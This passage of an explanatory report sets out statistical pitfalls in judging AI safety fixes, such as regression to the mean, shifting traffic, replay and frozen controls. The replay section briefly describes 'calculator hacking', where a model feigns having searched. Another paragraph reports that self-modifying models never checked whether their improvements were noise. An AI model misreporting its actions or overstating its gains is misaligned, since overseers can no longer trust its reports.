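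In the tests on real models, most of the apparent overstatement in the winner's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, came from comparing a single winner with a mixture of candidates. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. But the reference value was the performance of SIREN's own mixture, whereas a developer that plans to release one fix needs an estimate for that fix. With the setting used, a candidate that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11 per cent more weight, so the mixture performs much like the average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of the rule it describes, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

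Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck contributed to the top score on a leaderboard, which ranks many models by their scores on the same tasks. They do this without setting any tasks aside. From a benchmark with 500 tasks, they draw 268 at random, allowing repeats, and record how far the leading model's score in that sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and scale the average down because a smaller sample is noisier. They draw fewer than 500 tasks because the gaps between models on the full benchmark are partly luck, and full-sized samples would give those gaps too much influence over which model leads.

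Across 14 benchmarks, they applied the correction to half the tasks and checked it against the other half. The average error in the leader's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

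A developer could use this method on its candidate fixes if it kept the results of every candidate, including rejected ones, on every prompt. The correction does not account for candidates the developer designed after seeing earlier scores on the same test, or for the variation that would appear if the models answered the same prompts again. It can also overcorrect when the true differences between candidates are about as large as the noise.

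### Repairs for failed agents

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, provide a more direct test of fixes made after failures. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by teams of agents working on web tasks. Starting again without feedback, with up to three attempts, solved 6.9 per cent of them. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer before each new attempt solved 4.3 per cent, and adding a critic solved 3.7 per cent. Without the plain restarts for comparison, the feedback would have seemed to repair about one failure in 25. A repair aimed at the step where the run seemed to go wrong solved 20 per cent in a single attempt. Success was also unstable, as 39 of 54 runs that had succeeded failed at least once when the researchers repeated them three times.

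In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied how to choose among many possible repairs. Each repair replaced one action in a failed run, and the agent continued from there. They defined a repair's gain as the agent's success rate after the new action minus its success rate after the original one, since the original action might also succeed on another try. Subtracting the original action's success rate mattered most in a set of customer-service tasks, where the agent succeeded in half of its new attempts even with the original action.

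In Liao and Liang's household tasks, a failed run had about 18 candidate repairs, and they chose among them using five trial runs each. With so few trials, a repair can easily get a perfect score by luck. If all 18 repairs worked half the time, at least one would succeed in all five trials about 44 per cent of the time. Liao and Liang therefore scored the chosen repair on five other runs not used to choose it, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the runs. This removed the winner's curse, the upward bias that comes from picking the highest scorer, from the reported gain.

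On these fresh runs, the repairs that a small agent (Qwen2.5-7B) chose from its own trials raised its success rate by 82 percentage points. This gain was large partly because the candidates included actions from a planner that could see hidden information. When repairs were chosen using five trials from a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the gain was about 25 points smaller. Even 20 trials per repair with the larger model were no better for choosing repairs than one trial with the agent itself.

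More trials did not close the gap because the two models sometimes need different repairs. Liao and Liang took 37 failed runs for which the preferred repair differed between the models and retested both repairs to check whether the difference was due to chance. On average, each model still did better with its own preferred repair, by 33 points for the smaller model and 18 for the larger.

Further training had a still larger effect. When Liao and Liang trained the small agent on successful repairs and then used the new version to choose repairs for the old one, the choices lost 55 to 60 points. The new version could often succeed whichever repair it received, so its trials were a poor guide to which repairs would help the old version. The study used small open models and measured completed tasks, not safe behaviour. Still, a developer that chooses a filter or system prompt by testing it on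 one version of a model should test it again before releasing it with another.

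## Changes in users and reporting after an incident

In the comparisons so far, developers or researchers chose the test prompts. After a release, the prompts come from users, so the failure rate also varies with the mix of requests they send.

### How the traffic mix moves the failure rate

The failure rate of a live system is a sum over kinds of request:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of traffic × failure rate) for each kind

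Suppose a chatbot fails on 5 per cent of risky requests and 0.1 per cent of all others. In the week after a failure makes the news, risky requests make up 6 per cent of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 0.06 × 5 plus 0.94 × 0.1, or 0.394 per cent. A few weeks later, risky requests fall to 1.5 per cent of traffic, and the overall rate falls to about 0.174 per cent. The failure rate has dropped by 56 per cent with no change in how the model handles either kind of request. A developer that shipped a fix that did nothing in between could claim to have prevented more than half of the failures.

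Collecting more data doesn't expose this mistake. With a million requests a week, the standard error of the 0.394 per cent is about 0.006 percentage points, so the fall is far too large to be sampling noise. The overall rate did fall, but the fix didn't cause it.

A change in the traffic mix can also hide a fix that works. If a filter halves the failure rate on risky requests to 2.5 per cent while those requests grow from 1.5 to 6 per cent of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by 41 per cent, from 0.174 to 0.244 per cent, and the filter seems to have made failures more common.

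### What happens after a failure becomes public

When a failure attracts attention, people try to reproduce it, which raises the share of risky requests. Those who succeed are more likely to report it because they know others will be interested. After a few weeks most people lose interest, and risky requests and reports both fall back. The table shows an invented episode of this kind for an unchanged chatbot, with the same failure rates as before.

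| Week | Requests | Risky share | Failure rate | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 0.174% | 1,735 | 2% | 35 |
| Peak | 1,200,000 | 6% | 0.394% | 4,728 | 10% | 473 |
| Fading | 1,100,000 | 3% | 0.247% | 2,717 | 5% | 136 |
| After | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 0.174% | 1,735 | 2% | 35 |

Reports fall by 93 per cent from the peak to the last week. How good a fix looks depends largely on when it ships. A fix that does nothing seems to solve the problem if it ships in the peak week, but seems to cause the problem if it ships a week earlier.

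Google described the start of such an episode in May 2024, soon after it gave all US users AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with some search results. In *AI Overviews*, the company acknowledged some odd and inaccurate summaries. One drew on a satirical article to answer the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which Google said "practically no one" had asked before screenshots of the answer spread. Google also reported new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and many faked screenshots of summaries.

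Google made more than a dozen changes in 2024, including better detection of nonsensical searches. A later drop in ridiculous answers would have been weak evidence that these changes worked, because people were bound to tire of asking about eating rocks. In April 2025, users began a new game of inventing sayings and asking Google to explain them. Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) gives the example "an empty cat is worth a dog's ransom". The new game shows that a quiet period can end as soon as people think of something new to try. It doesn't prove that the 2024 changes had failed, since an invented saying is harder to recognise as nonsense than a question about eating rocks.

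An incident can be followed by a very large number of copycat requests. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and on 31 December X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number then fell sharply. But the online publication Indicator had expected the requests to die down anyway as the trend passed, so we can't tell from the daily count alone how much of the fall was due to the limit.

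### Passing spikes and lasting changes

Only some of these false improvements are regression to the mean. Suppose the risky share is usually about 1.5 per cent but occasionally jumps for a week or two, and the developer ships a fix whenever the overall failure rate passes 0.3 per cent. With the failure rates in the example, that happens when the risky share passes about 4 per cent. The developer is then selecting weeks with an unusual traffic mix, so the false improvement is regression to the mean, caused by chance variation in the mix. Using a long run of earlier weeks as the baseline would remove most of it.

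A lasting change in users or in reporting can also make a useless fix look effective, but this error is different from regression to the mean. If a developer signs a contract with thousands of schools, homework questions may permanently lower the share of risky ones. If it replaces a one-click report button with a long form, reports may halve and stay at that level. The error can occur even if the fix wasn't released in response to a bad week, so a fix scheduled a year in advance can look effective for the same reason. A longer baseline doesn't help, because all the earlier weeks had the old users or the old button. The formula for the fall after an inert fix doesn't help either, because it predicts a return to the old average, and the average has changed.

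A surge in use can also last. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 million people started using Google's Gemini app within a week of the release of its image model Nano Banana in late 2025. These new users had made more than 200 million images by then, and the total had passed 50 billion by May 2026. This surge followed a product launch, not an incident, but it shows that a developer can't assume new users will leave when the excitement fades.

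### Two agents in daily use

Some of the traffic in a live system's logs doesn't come from ordinary users. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. Of the 120 sessions they sampled for review, 13 came from a single internal account. They removed that account's traffic, along with clicks on prompts that the product itself suggested, which together made up 16.1 per cent of all turns (a turn is one request and its answer).

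The suggested prompts lowered the measured failure rate because the agent had already stored the long reports for them. Only 0.2 per cent of those reports failed to complete, compared with 7.9 per cent for real users. If half of one month's long reports came from clicks on suggested prompts, the failure rate would appear to be about 4 per cent. Engineers who check a fix by repeatedly testing it on the live system can distort its failure rate in the same way.

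Ren and Ahn also measured how often a comparison would find a difference where none existed. They randomly split the agent's 1,136 users into two halves, compared the halves on seven measures, and repeated this 4,000 times. A standard test that treated every turn as independent found at least one significant difference in 98 per cent of the splits. With seven independent measures, this would have happened only about 28 per cent of the time. The figure was higher because one person's turns tend to resemble each other, so a few heavy users could shift the rate of whichever half they landed in.

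Ren and Ahn then used a test that allowed for this, setting its thresholds on half of the splits. On the other half, it raised false alarms only 4.5 per cent of the time. But it could reliably detect only large changes. The agent failed on 3.6 per cent of turns, and that rate had to rise by 3.2 percentage points for the test to detect the change four times out of five. If falls are about as hard to detect as rises, a fix would have to remove nearly all of the failures for the test to detect the improvement as reliably.

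Ren and Ahn's two halves came from the same period, so nothing could change between them. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed a video job-interview agent from March to August 2026, while its reviewers, software and interviewees were all changing. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. One reviewer worked throughout. Another joined in May and scored about half of each later batch.

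The new reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer on an index of technical quality. As a result, the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. When Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this difference, they found a rise of 0.102 a month. The first reviewer's scores alone rose by a similar amount, 0.124 a month.

The new reviewer flagged critical failures, such as sound and picture badly out of sync, 2.2 percentage points less often. The raw rate of critical failures fell by 1.16 points a month, but the adjusted rate fell by only 0.78, which could have been chance. If a fix had shipped in May, part of its apparent effect would have come from the new reviewer's leniency. A developer can prevent this by having the same reviewer score part of every batch. When switching judge models, the developer can likewise have one model score part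 of every batch.

The index also moved when the firm had made no new release. Its largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the most recent release. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unrecorded change to the agent, an update by the company that supplied its model, or a change in who was interviewed. Software jobs had grown from 17 to 27 per cent of interviews between March and May. A fix that had no effect would have looked like a clear success if the firm had released it in the last week of May.

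### Counting reports per use

Developers often learn about failures from complaints, which depend on more than the failure rate. Zhang and Esposito write the number of complaints as

complaints = readiness to complain × number of sessions × chance of failure + noise

where readiness is the probability that a user who meets a failure reports it. Dividing by the number of sessions removes the effect of a busier or quieter week, but it leaves changes in readiness and in the traffic mix. In the invented episode, reports per million requests still fall by 91 per cent from the peak to the last week.

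A control category can remove more of the distortion caused by changes in reporting. This is a type of complaint that comes from the same users through the same channel but is unrelated to the fix. If publicity makes users five times as likely to report every kind of problem, that change alone doesn't affect the ratio of the two kinds of complaint. In the invented episode, the ratio would fall by 56 per cent, entirely because of the traffic mix. The method works less well if publicity mainly encourages people to report the failure they have read about.

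Zhang and Esposito used both methods on the interview agent's support tickets. Between May and September, tickets about interviews grew by 3.7 per cent a month, which could have been chance. But the number of interviews roughly doubled, so tickets per interview fell by about 7 per cent a month. The ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by 10 per cent a month. From June to August it fell by 18 per cent a month, but it was near a peak in June, and starting from a peak can exaggerate a decline.

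Neither method deals with invented reports, like the faked screenshots of Google's summaries, so a developer should first check its logs to verify each complaint. Users who give up without complaining are harder to find. Ren and Ahn warn that these users tend to leave first and that a developer shouldn't count their silence as success.

A random sample of the system's output does not depend on who chooses to complain. Conger and colleagues report that during the Grok surge, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled 20,000 of the images at random and estimated that 65 per cent were sexualised. The New York Times used a narrower measure that covered only images of women and put the share at 41 per cent or more. Either figure could serve as a baseline if the later measurement used the same definition.

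### Reweighting to a fixed mix

A developer can remove the effect of a changing mix by measuring the failure rate for each kind of request and combining the rates with the same shares before and after the fix:

adjusted rate = sum of (fixed share × observed failure rate) for each kind

In the 56 per cent example, the failure rates for risky and other requests never change, so the adjusted rate doesn't either. If a filter does cut the failure rate on risky requests from 5 to 4 per cent, the adjusted rate falls by 15 per cent using the peak mix, in which 6 per cent of requests are risky, and by 9 per cent using the ordinary mix, in which 1.5 per cent are. The ordinary mix better reflects the benefit in a normal week, and the peak mix the benefit in the next surge. The developer should choose one before seeing the results.

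The same arithmetic corrects a sample that deliberately includes too many difficult cases. Ren and Ahn reviewed 107 sessions chosen this way and weighted each type of session by its count in the logs divided by its count in the sample.

To reweight, a developer has to sort its traffic by type. Tucker-Ray and colleagues did this for 2.1 million Gemini conversations involving images, without anyone reading the prompts. Software grouped similar conversations and released only summaries, with a mathematical limit on what the summaries could reveal about any one conversation. The researchers then matched the groups to trends reported in the press and on social media, which separated viral requests from uses such as advertising and teaching. A developer could track copycat requests after an incident in a similar way.

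Reweighting fails if the kinds of request are too broad. Suppose half of the risky requests at the peak copy a famous prompt that fails 8 per cent of the time, and the other half fail 2 per cent of the time, so that risky requests fail 5 per cent of the time overall. Once people stop copying the prompt, risky requests fail only 2 per cent of the time, and even the adjusted rate falls by 46 per cent with no change to the model. People can also make the same request for different reasons. Indicator noticed that many of the later requests to undress people in photographs seemed to come from adult performers using pictures of themselves, a much less harmful use than the one that caused the outcry.

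Small samples also make the adjusted rate imprecise. If a chatbot receives only 10,000 requests a week and 150 are risky, reweighting the risky requests to 6 per cent of traffic makes each one count four times. The adjusted rate of 0.394 per cent then has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

Reweighting can also hide some of a fix's real benefit. Users of Ren and Ahn's agent repeated their request 51.5 per cent of the time after a failed answer, but 12.6 per cent of the time after a successful one. Failures therefore lead to more requests of the kind that fails. A good fix reduces these repeats as well as the failure rate, but an adjustment that holds the mix of requests constant leaves out the drop in repeats.

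### Replaying stored requests

A developer can also take users' changing behaviour out of the comparison by replaying old requests. It stores a random sample of real requests, each with the preceding conversation, then runs both the old and new versions on the whole sample and has the same judge score all the answers. The old version has to answer again because its stored answers from an incident week partly reflect the bad luck that made the week stand out.

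Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave. For each replay, they took a conversation with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared this method with an existing OpenAI test of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the test built from old failures did so in seven.

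Replay was less impressive when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming each type of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

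Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the live system. A developer that measured the old version live and the new one by replay could therefore see a fall of 95 per cent that its fix did not cause. If both versions go through the same replay, much of this error should cancel out.

Stored requests also go out of date. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. Even recent traffic can change quickly. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

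A replay can find only failures that its sample can trigger. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a one in ten chance of including it. Williams and colleagues also had to leave out conversations with attached files, business accounts and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so their sample would miss a failure that happens only with an uploaded document.

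Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between giving the new model the tool results recorded in the original run and running the task again on live systems, where the results differ because the world has changed. Recorded results are repeatable, but they don't cover cases where the new model uses a tool in a way the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the missing tools, using the original run, a copy of the code from the time, and other records. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair did about as well as chance, choosing the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time.

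The earlier turns in a stored conversation also contain the old model's answers, and a user who had received different answers might have asked something else. Suppose a fix halves the chance that a risky request gets a harmful answer, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, but its blunt refusals lead every user to try twice instead of once. Replaying the stored conversations would show that failures had halved. In real use, 4.9 per cent of those users would get a harmful answer, almost as many as before.

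In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting the share of bad replies, which does halve in this example. To find out how many people still get a harmful answer, a developer has to observe how users respond to the new version, ideally by randomly assigning live users to the two versions.

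## Comparing the fix with doing nothing

A developer can find out how much of an improvement would have happened anyway by observing a system that did not get the fix. Medical researchers use control groups for the same purpose, and one of their trials shows how large the error can be without a control group.

### The hospital patients of Camden

A coalition of healthcare providers in Camden, New Jersey, used daily hospital records to find the patients who were admitted most often. After these patients went home, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, arranged appointments and helped with medicines and benefits. The programme became famous, and federal money helped spread it to other cities. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested it by randomly assigning 800 patients to either the programme or usual care.

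To join the trial, a patient had to be in hospital and to have had at least one other stay in the previous six months, so the share with a stay in that period was 100 per cent by design. In the six months after leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of the programme's patients went back, a fall of 38 percentage points in a before-and-after comparison. But the control group's share fell about as much, to 61.7 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that the programme raised the chance of returning by 0.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 7.6.

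A different baseline would have made the programme look harmful. Only about a third of its patients had been in hospital between 12 and 18 months before they joined, so the share with a hospital stay rose by 29 points compared with that period. Neither the 38-point fall nor the 29-point rise measures the programme's effect.

The trial makes a fall of more than six points unlikely, but the visits may have had a smaller benefit. Other programmes for such patients were starting in Camden at the time, and the researchers couldn't measure what help the control group got from them.

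Trott describes a similar result for a programme that gave fresh food and nutrition lessons to people with diabetes. Their blood sugar improved, but the control group's improved about as much. But some other programmes that start from a bad result do work. Tutoring, for example, consistently improved pupils' learning across 96 randomised evaluations.

### A second baseline and fresh prompts

The cheapest precaution is a second baseline taken before the fix, although it works poorly if the bad luck lasts.

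The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial of care for people with problems in several areas of their lives, includes this precaution. Groups of participants start the new care at different times, and the researchers observe each group for between two and eight months beforehand. They expect participants to use less care during the wait, and longer waits should make that drop easier to see. A developer could similarly delay some fixes to see what happens without them, but only for faults that are safe to leave alone.

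Rerunning the same prompts can't show whether a fix works on other prompts. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks the exact wording of every prompt that failed. Failures on those prompts drop to zero and stay there, but a user who changes one word still gets the harmful answer. New prompts of the same kind would expose the problem, but the developer needs to run them both before and after the fix.

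### Testing a frozen copy

A frozen copy is the unrepaired model, kept and tested again alongside the repaired one. It differs from a second baseline because both models are tested at the same time, with the same prompts, judge and server conditions.

Suppose 200 prompts in a large test suite each made a chatbot fail once. The developer applies a fix, then runs those 200 prompts on both the repaired model and a frozen copy of the original.

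| Run | Failures in 200 prompts | Fall from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| First run, used to choose the prompts | 200 | – |
| Frozen copy, run again | 74 | 63% |
| Repaired model | 60 | 70% |

The repaired model failed 19 per cent less often than the frozen copy (60 failures instead of 74). Failures fell by 63 per cent in the frozen copy, which had no fix. Without the frozen copy for comparison, the developer would report that the fix had cut failures by 70 per cent.

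Even the 19 per cent could be luck. The failure rates are 37 and 30 per cent, a difference of seven points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 2 points worse to 16 points better. Two equally safe models would differ by at least seven points about one time in seven.

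Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can also compare them prompt by prompt. Only prompts that one model failed and the other passed help to distinguish them. If there were 40 such prompts, and the frozen copy failed 27 and the repaired model 13, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 26. If there were 80, split 47 to 33, the gap would still be 14 failures, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. Without pairing the results by prompt, the developer would need about 700 prompts of this kind to detect a true difference of seven percentage points four times out of five.

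AI models that revise their own instructions don't seem to check whether results would have improved without the change. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) examined 631 notes in which models explained or evaluated their changes. In these notes, the models never considered that an apparent improvement might be noise, and never reran a test to find out.

The frozen copy has to be run again rather than judged by its old scores. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes models that rewrite the software an agent uses to play games. One rewrite had raised the agent's score from 20 to 54, and another had lowered it from 28 to 13. The researchers chose these two rewrites for their extreme results, so they expected both changes to shrink on a second test. They ran the original and rewritten software three times each and compared only the new scores, because the model's supplier might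 have changed something since the first test.

### Sham fixes

A frozen copy shows what happens without a fix, but not which part of the fix helped. An instruction that interrupts an agent might help only because the agent stops and looks again. Researchers can test this with a sham fix, which interrupts the agent at the same moments but leaves out the specific advice.

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested instructions written in response to an agent's past failures. In one failure, the agent started a server, confirmed it worked and then finished, which shut the server down. The new instruction was to restart the server in a way that would keep it running. The instructions covered 14 tasks, and Agarwal and Jain ran each task twice under each of five conditions, in random order.

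| Condition | Successes in 28 attempts |
|---|---|
| No added instruction | 11 (39%) |
| Instructions based on past failures | 17 (61%) |
| Sham, with general advice at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| General request to verify the work | 11 (39%) |
| General request to reconsider | 12 (43%) |

The real instructions outperformed the sham by 25 points, but the interval runs from 7 to 46 points, and the main significance test narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.061). There is further evidence that the real instructions mattered, because the agent took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with them and in 11 to 14 of 24 under the other conditions.

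Agarwal and Jain also ran the whole benchmark with and without the instructions, on different dates. In those runs, successes on the same 14 tasks rose from 10 to 20, compared with 11 to 17 in the randomised test, although chance could explain the difference between the two gains. The tasks came from the set used to develop the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the instructions work on new tasks. Both researchers co-founded the company that develops the software for delivering them.

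Luan and colleagues used a similar control. Their targeted repair solved 20 per cent of failed runs, while stepping in at a random point solved 3.7 per cent.

The plain restarts also show why a developer should count completed tasks as well as check whether the old error has gone. The original failure came back in 68 per cent of restarts, so it disappeared about a third of the time with no repair. But in most of those cases the agent failed in some other way, and in a few the original failure had come back and the judge missed it.

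### An untrained model that seemed to change

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest use of a frozen control in AI research. The researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems and recorded which problems it gained or lost the ability to solve. As the control, they ran the same tests on a copy that did not get this training.

The untrained copy answered 200 problems once each at temperature zero, then answered them all again. On the second run, it seemed to lose nine problems and gain six. A researcher seeing this in a trained model might have concluded that training destroyed more ability than it added. Most of the changes came from batching on the server. With 128 answers per problem and a rule that ignored small movements around 50 per cent, the untrained copy lost one problem and gained none.

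The number of tests matters too, because each one gives a model another chance to seem to change. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, the untrained model seemed to gain four and lose five between two tests. Over four tests, the number each trained model took, it typically gained ten and lost eight. The model trained with STaR, a form of self-training, gained 149 and lost 106. Comparison with the untrained model therefore confirmed that training had caused real losses, even though average accuracy rose by 5.6 points.

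A safety test misled the researchers because it was too small. On ten prompts that a safe model should refuse, the refusal rate fell by ten points after STaR training, which fitted earlier reports that this kind of training weakens safety. But a change on one of the ten prompts moves the rate by ten points. When the researchers ran the test three times with 50 prompts on the same stored models, the rate fell by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points.

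A second form of self-training treats the model's most common answer as the correct one. For this form, the three falls were 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant, so a team that ran the test only once could have reported it as a finding. Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. A fall within that limit could still be large enough to matter, and they would need many more prompts to detect it.

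A control that they measured only once then misled them too. They took exam problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and counted a problem as learned if a later model solved it at least once. When they tested the untrained model again, seven of 25 problems counted as learned by this rule. It had solved each of the seven exactly once, so they tried requiring two correct answers, which reduced the false count to zero.

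The study tested the untrained model 11 separate times. When Xu and colleagues compared every test with every other, the stricter rule gave an average false rate of 5.8 per cent. The most-common-answer method had scored 4.8 per cent, which is no better than that average, although it looks like a small gain beside a control of zero.

One control test is therefore not enough, and neither are four. Depending on which four of the 11 tests the researchers used, the estimated false rate ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent. It took nine tests to keep every estimate within two percentage points of the estimate from all 11. A study with many training runs can get these extra tests without additional work, because each run already starts with a test of the same untrained model.

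Xu and colleagues pooled all 11 tests of the untrained model into one baseline, with 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked each problem separately for improvement. When they left out each test in turn and treated it as if it came from a new model, they found no false improvements. As a positive control, they applied the same method to a model trained on a stronger model's answers, where a real improvement was expected. They found improvements on 36 of 60 problems, which showed that the method could detect a real effect.

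Comparing the fixed model with a frozen, untrained copy doesn't correct a measurement problem that the fix creates. One model that learned from a stronger one also copied its long-winded style, and the share of its answers that ran past the length limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. The scorer counted these unfinished answers as wrong, so the most effective training seemed to do the most damage. The untrained copy's answers didn't reveal the problem, because their style hadn't changed.

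### Controls for retraining

If the fix involves retraining, a frozen copy keeps the old model's bad luck in training. In the earlier example of an unlucky model retrained with useless safety examples, the new model would on average fail about 30 per cent less often than the frozen copy, even on the same test on the same day.

A better control is a model retrained in the same way without the new safety examples. If the examples are useless, both retrained models have the same expected failure rate, so on average the comparison shows no effect. But either model might fail less often just because of its random seed, so the developer needs to train several models with the examples and several without.

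The self-training experiments show how misleading one seed can be. With the most-common-answer method, accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the other two. For every problem it gained, the model lost 0.55 problems with the first seed, but 1.53 and 1.33 with the others. A conventional confidence interval for the first ratio, which accounts only for the choice of problems, was about 0.46 to 0.79 and excluded the ratios from the other two seeds. STaR was more consistent, gaining 5.6 to 6.9 points on all three seeds.

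Xu and colleagues spent $282 on the extra seeds and $27 on the frozen copy and repeated answers. Both would cost far more for a large commercial model, but retraining would probably still be the more expensive part.

### Fixes that break what worked

A comparison limited to past failures can miss new failures that a fix causes. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that monitored an agent and, when it predicted failure, either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Its predictions were accurate, rating an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94 per cent of the time.

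They ran the same tasks with and without the interventions. The recovery rate r is the share of failed tasks that succeeded with interventions, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that failed with them. If p is the agent's failure rate without interventions, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Stepping in helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d).

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, stepping in rescued about 12 per cent of the runs that would have failed (r) and spoiled about 56 per cent of those that would have succeeded (d). At these rates, stepping in helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than about 82 per cent of the time (0.56 ÷ 0.68). The agent failed about 89 per cent of the time, so stepping in should have helped, and it did. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.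 For an agent that failed half the time, the same recovery and disruption rates would lower the success rate by 22 points.

Interventions did much more harm on tasks where agents succeeded more often. One agent's success rate on general-knowledge questions fell from 64 per cent to between 35 and 39 per cent, depending on the kind of intervention. In one run of 100 questions with another agent, interventions corrected seven failures but disrupted 11 successes.

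That second agent answered 57 per cent of questions correctly when left alone, 51 per cent when the small model chose the moments to intervene, and 49 per cent when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all, and choosing the timing reduced it only slightly. In every disrupted case, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps.

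Some of the recoveries and disruptions must be due to chance. If the intervention did nothing, they would be equally common on average, so p × r would equal (1 − p) × d, and the threshold would equal the agent's own failure rate. Chance changes therefore tend to cancel out in the overall effect, but they inflate both r and d.

Applying the 82 per cent threshold to another agent is therefore risky, and Vasudev and colleagues advise a new pilot for each one. The disruption rate is also uncertain, because the agent in the pilot succeeded on only about one task in nine. Running that agent twice without interventions would show how many of the changes were due to chance.

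### Live traffic and the risk of leaving a fault in place

The strongest design randomly assigns live users to the old and new versions, because it includes how people really use the system and react to its answers. Software companies test releases in a similar way. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small share of traffic to the new version and comparing it with the rest. Google prefers this to a before-and-after comparison because conditions change over time. For example, a version released on a Monday may look different simply because people use the service differently at weekends.

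If 0.174 per cent of requests lead to a harmful answer, as in an ordinary week in the earlier example, the developer would need about 27,000 requests to each version to detect a halving of that rate four times out of five. The real number would be higher, because this calculation assumes that requests are independent and they aren't. The developer should assign each user to one version instead of assigning each request separately. Otherwise an answer from one version may affect a person's next request, which might go to the other version.

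A developer can release an urgent fix immediately and still compare it with doing nothing. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model in a closed test environment, where it has no users, and runs both models on fresh prompts or stored requests. If a chatbot has told users how to hurt themselves, for example, the developer can't justify keeping it in service for half of them as a control, but can still test the frozen copy.

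For less serious faults, leaving some users with the old version may be acceptable, especially if nobody knows whether the fix helps. A fix can be the riskier choice, as it was for the agents that did worse with interventions. A developer can limit the harm from a bad fix by releasing it to a small group first. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of traffic adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

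Offline tests miss some of what happens in real use. Google notes that artificial requests can exercise most of a program's code but few of the states that stored data and earlier requests create in a live system. Copies of live traffic are more realistic, but the versions with and without the fix may interfere with each other if they share stored data. Tests can also cause real harm, since artificial requests to a billing system might charge real customers, and an agent being tested might send real emails or make real purchases.

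Offline prompts also can't show how users and attackers will respond to the fix. If the old model is too dangerous to redeploy, the developer can still randomly assign users to two different fixes. That would show which works better in real use, but the developer would need to compare them with the frozen copy to learn whether either is better than no fix.

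## Correcting the estimate when no comparison was kept

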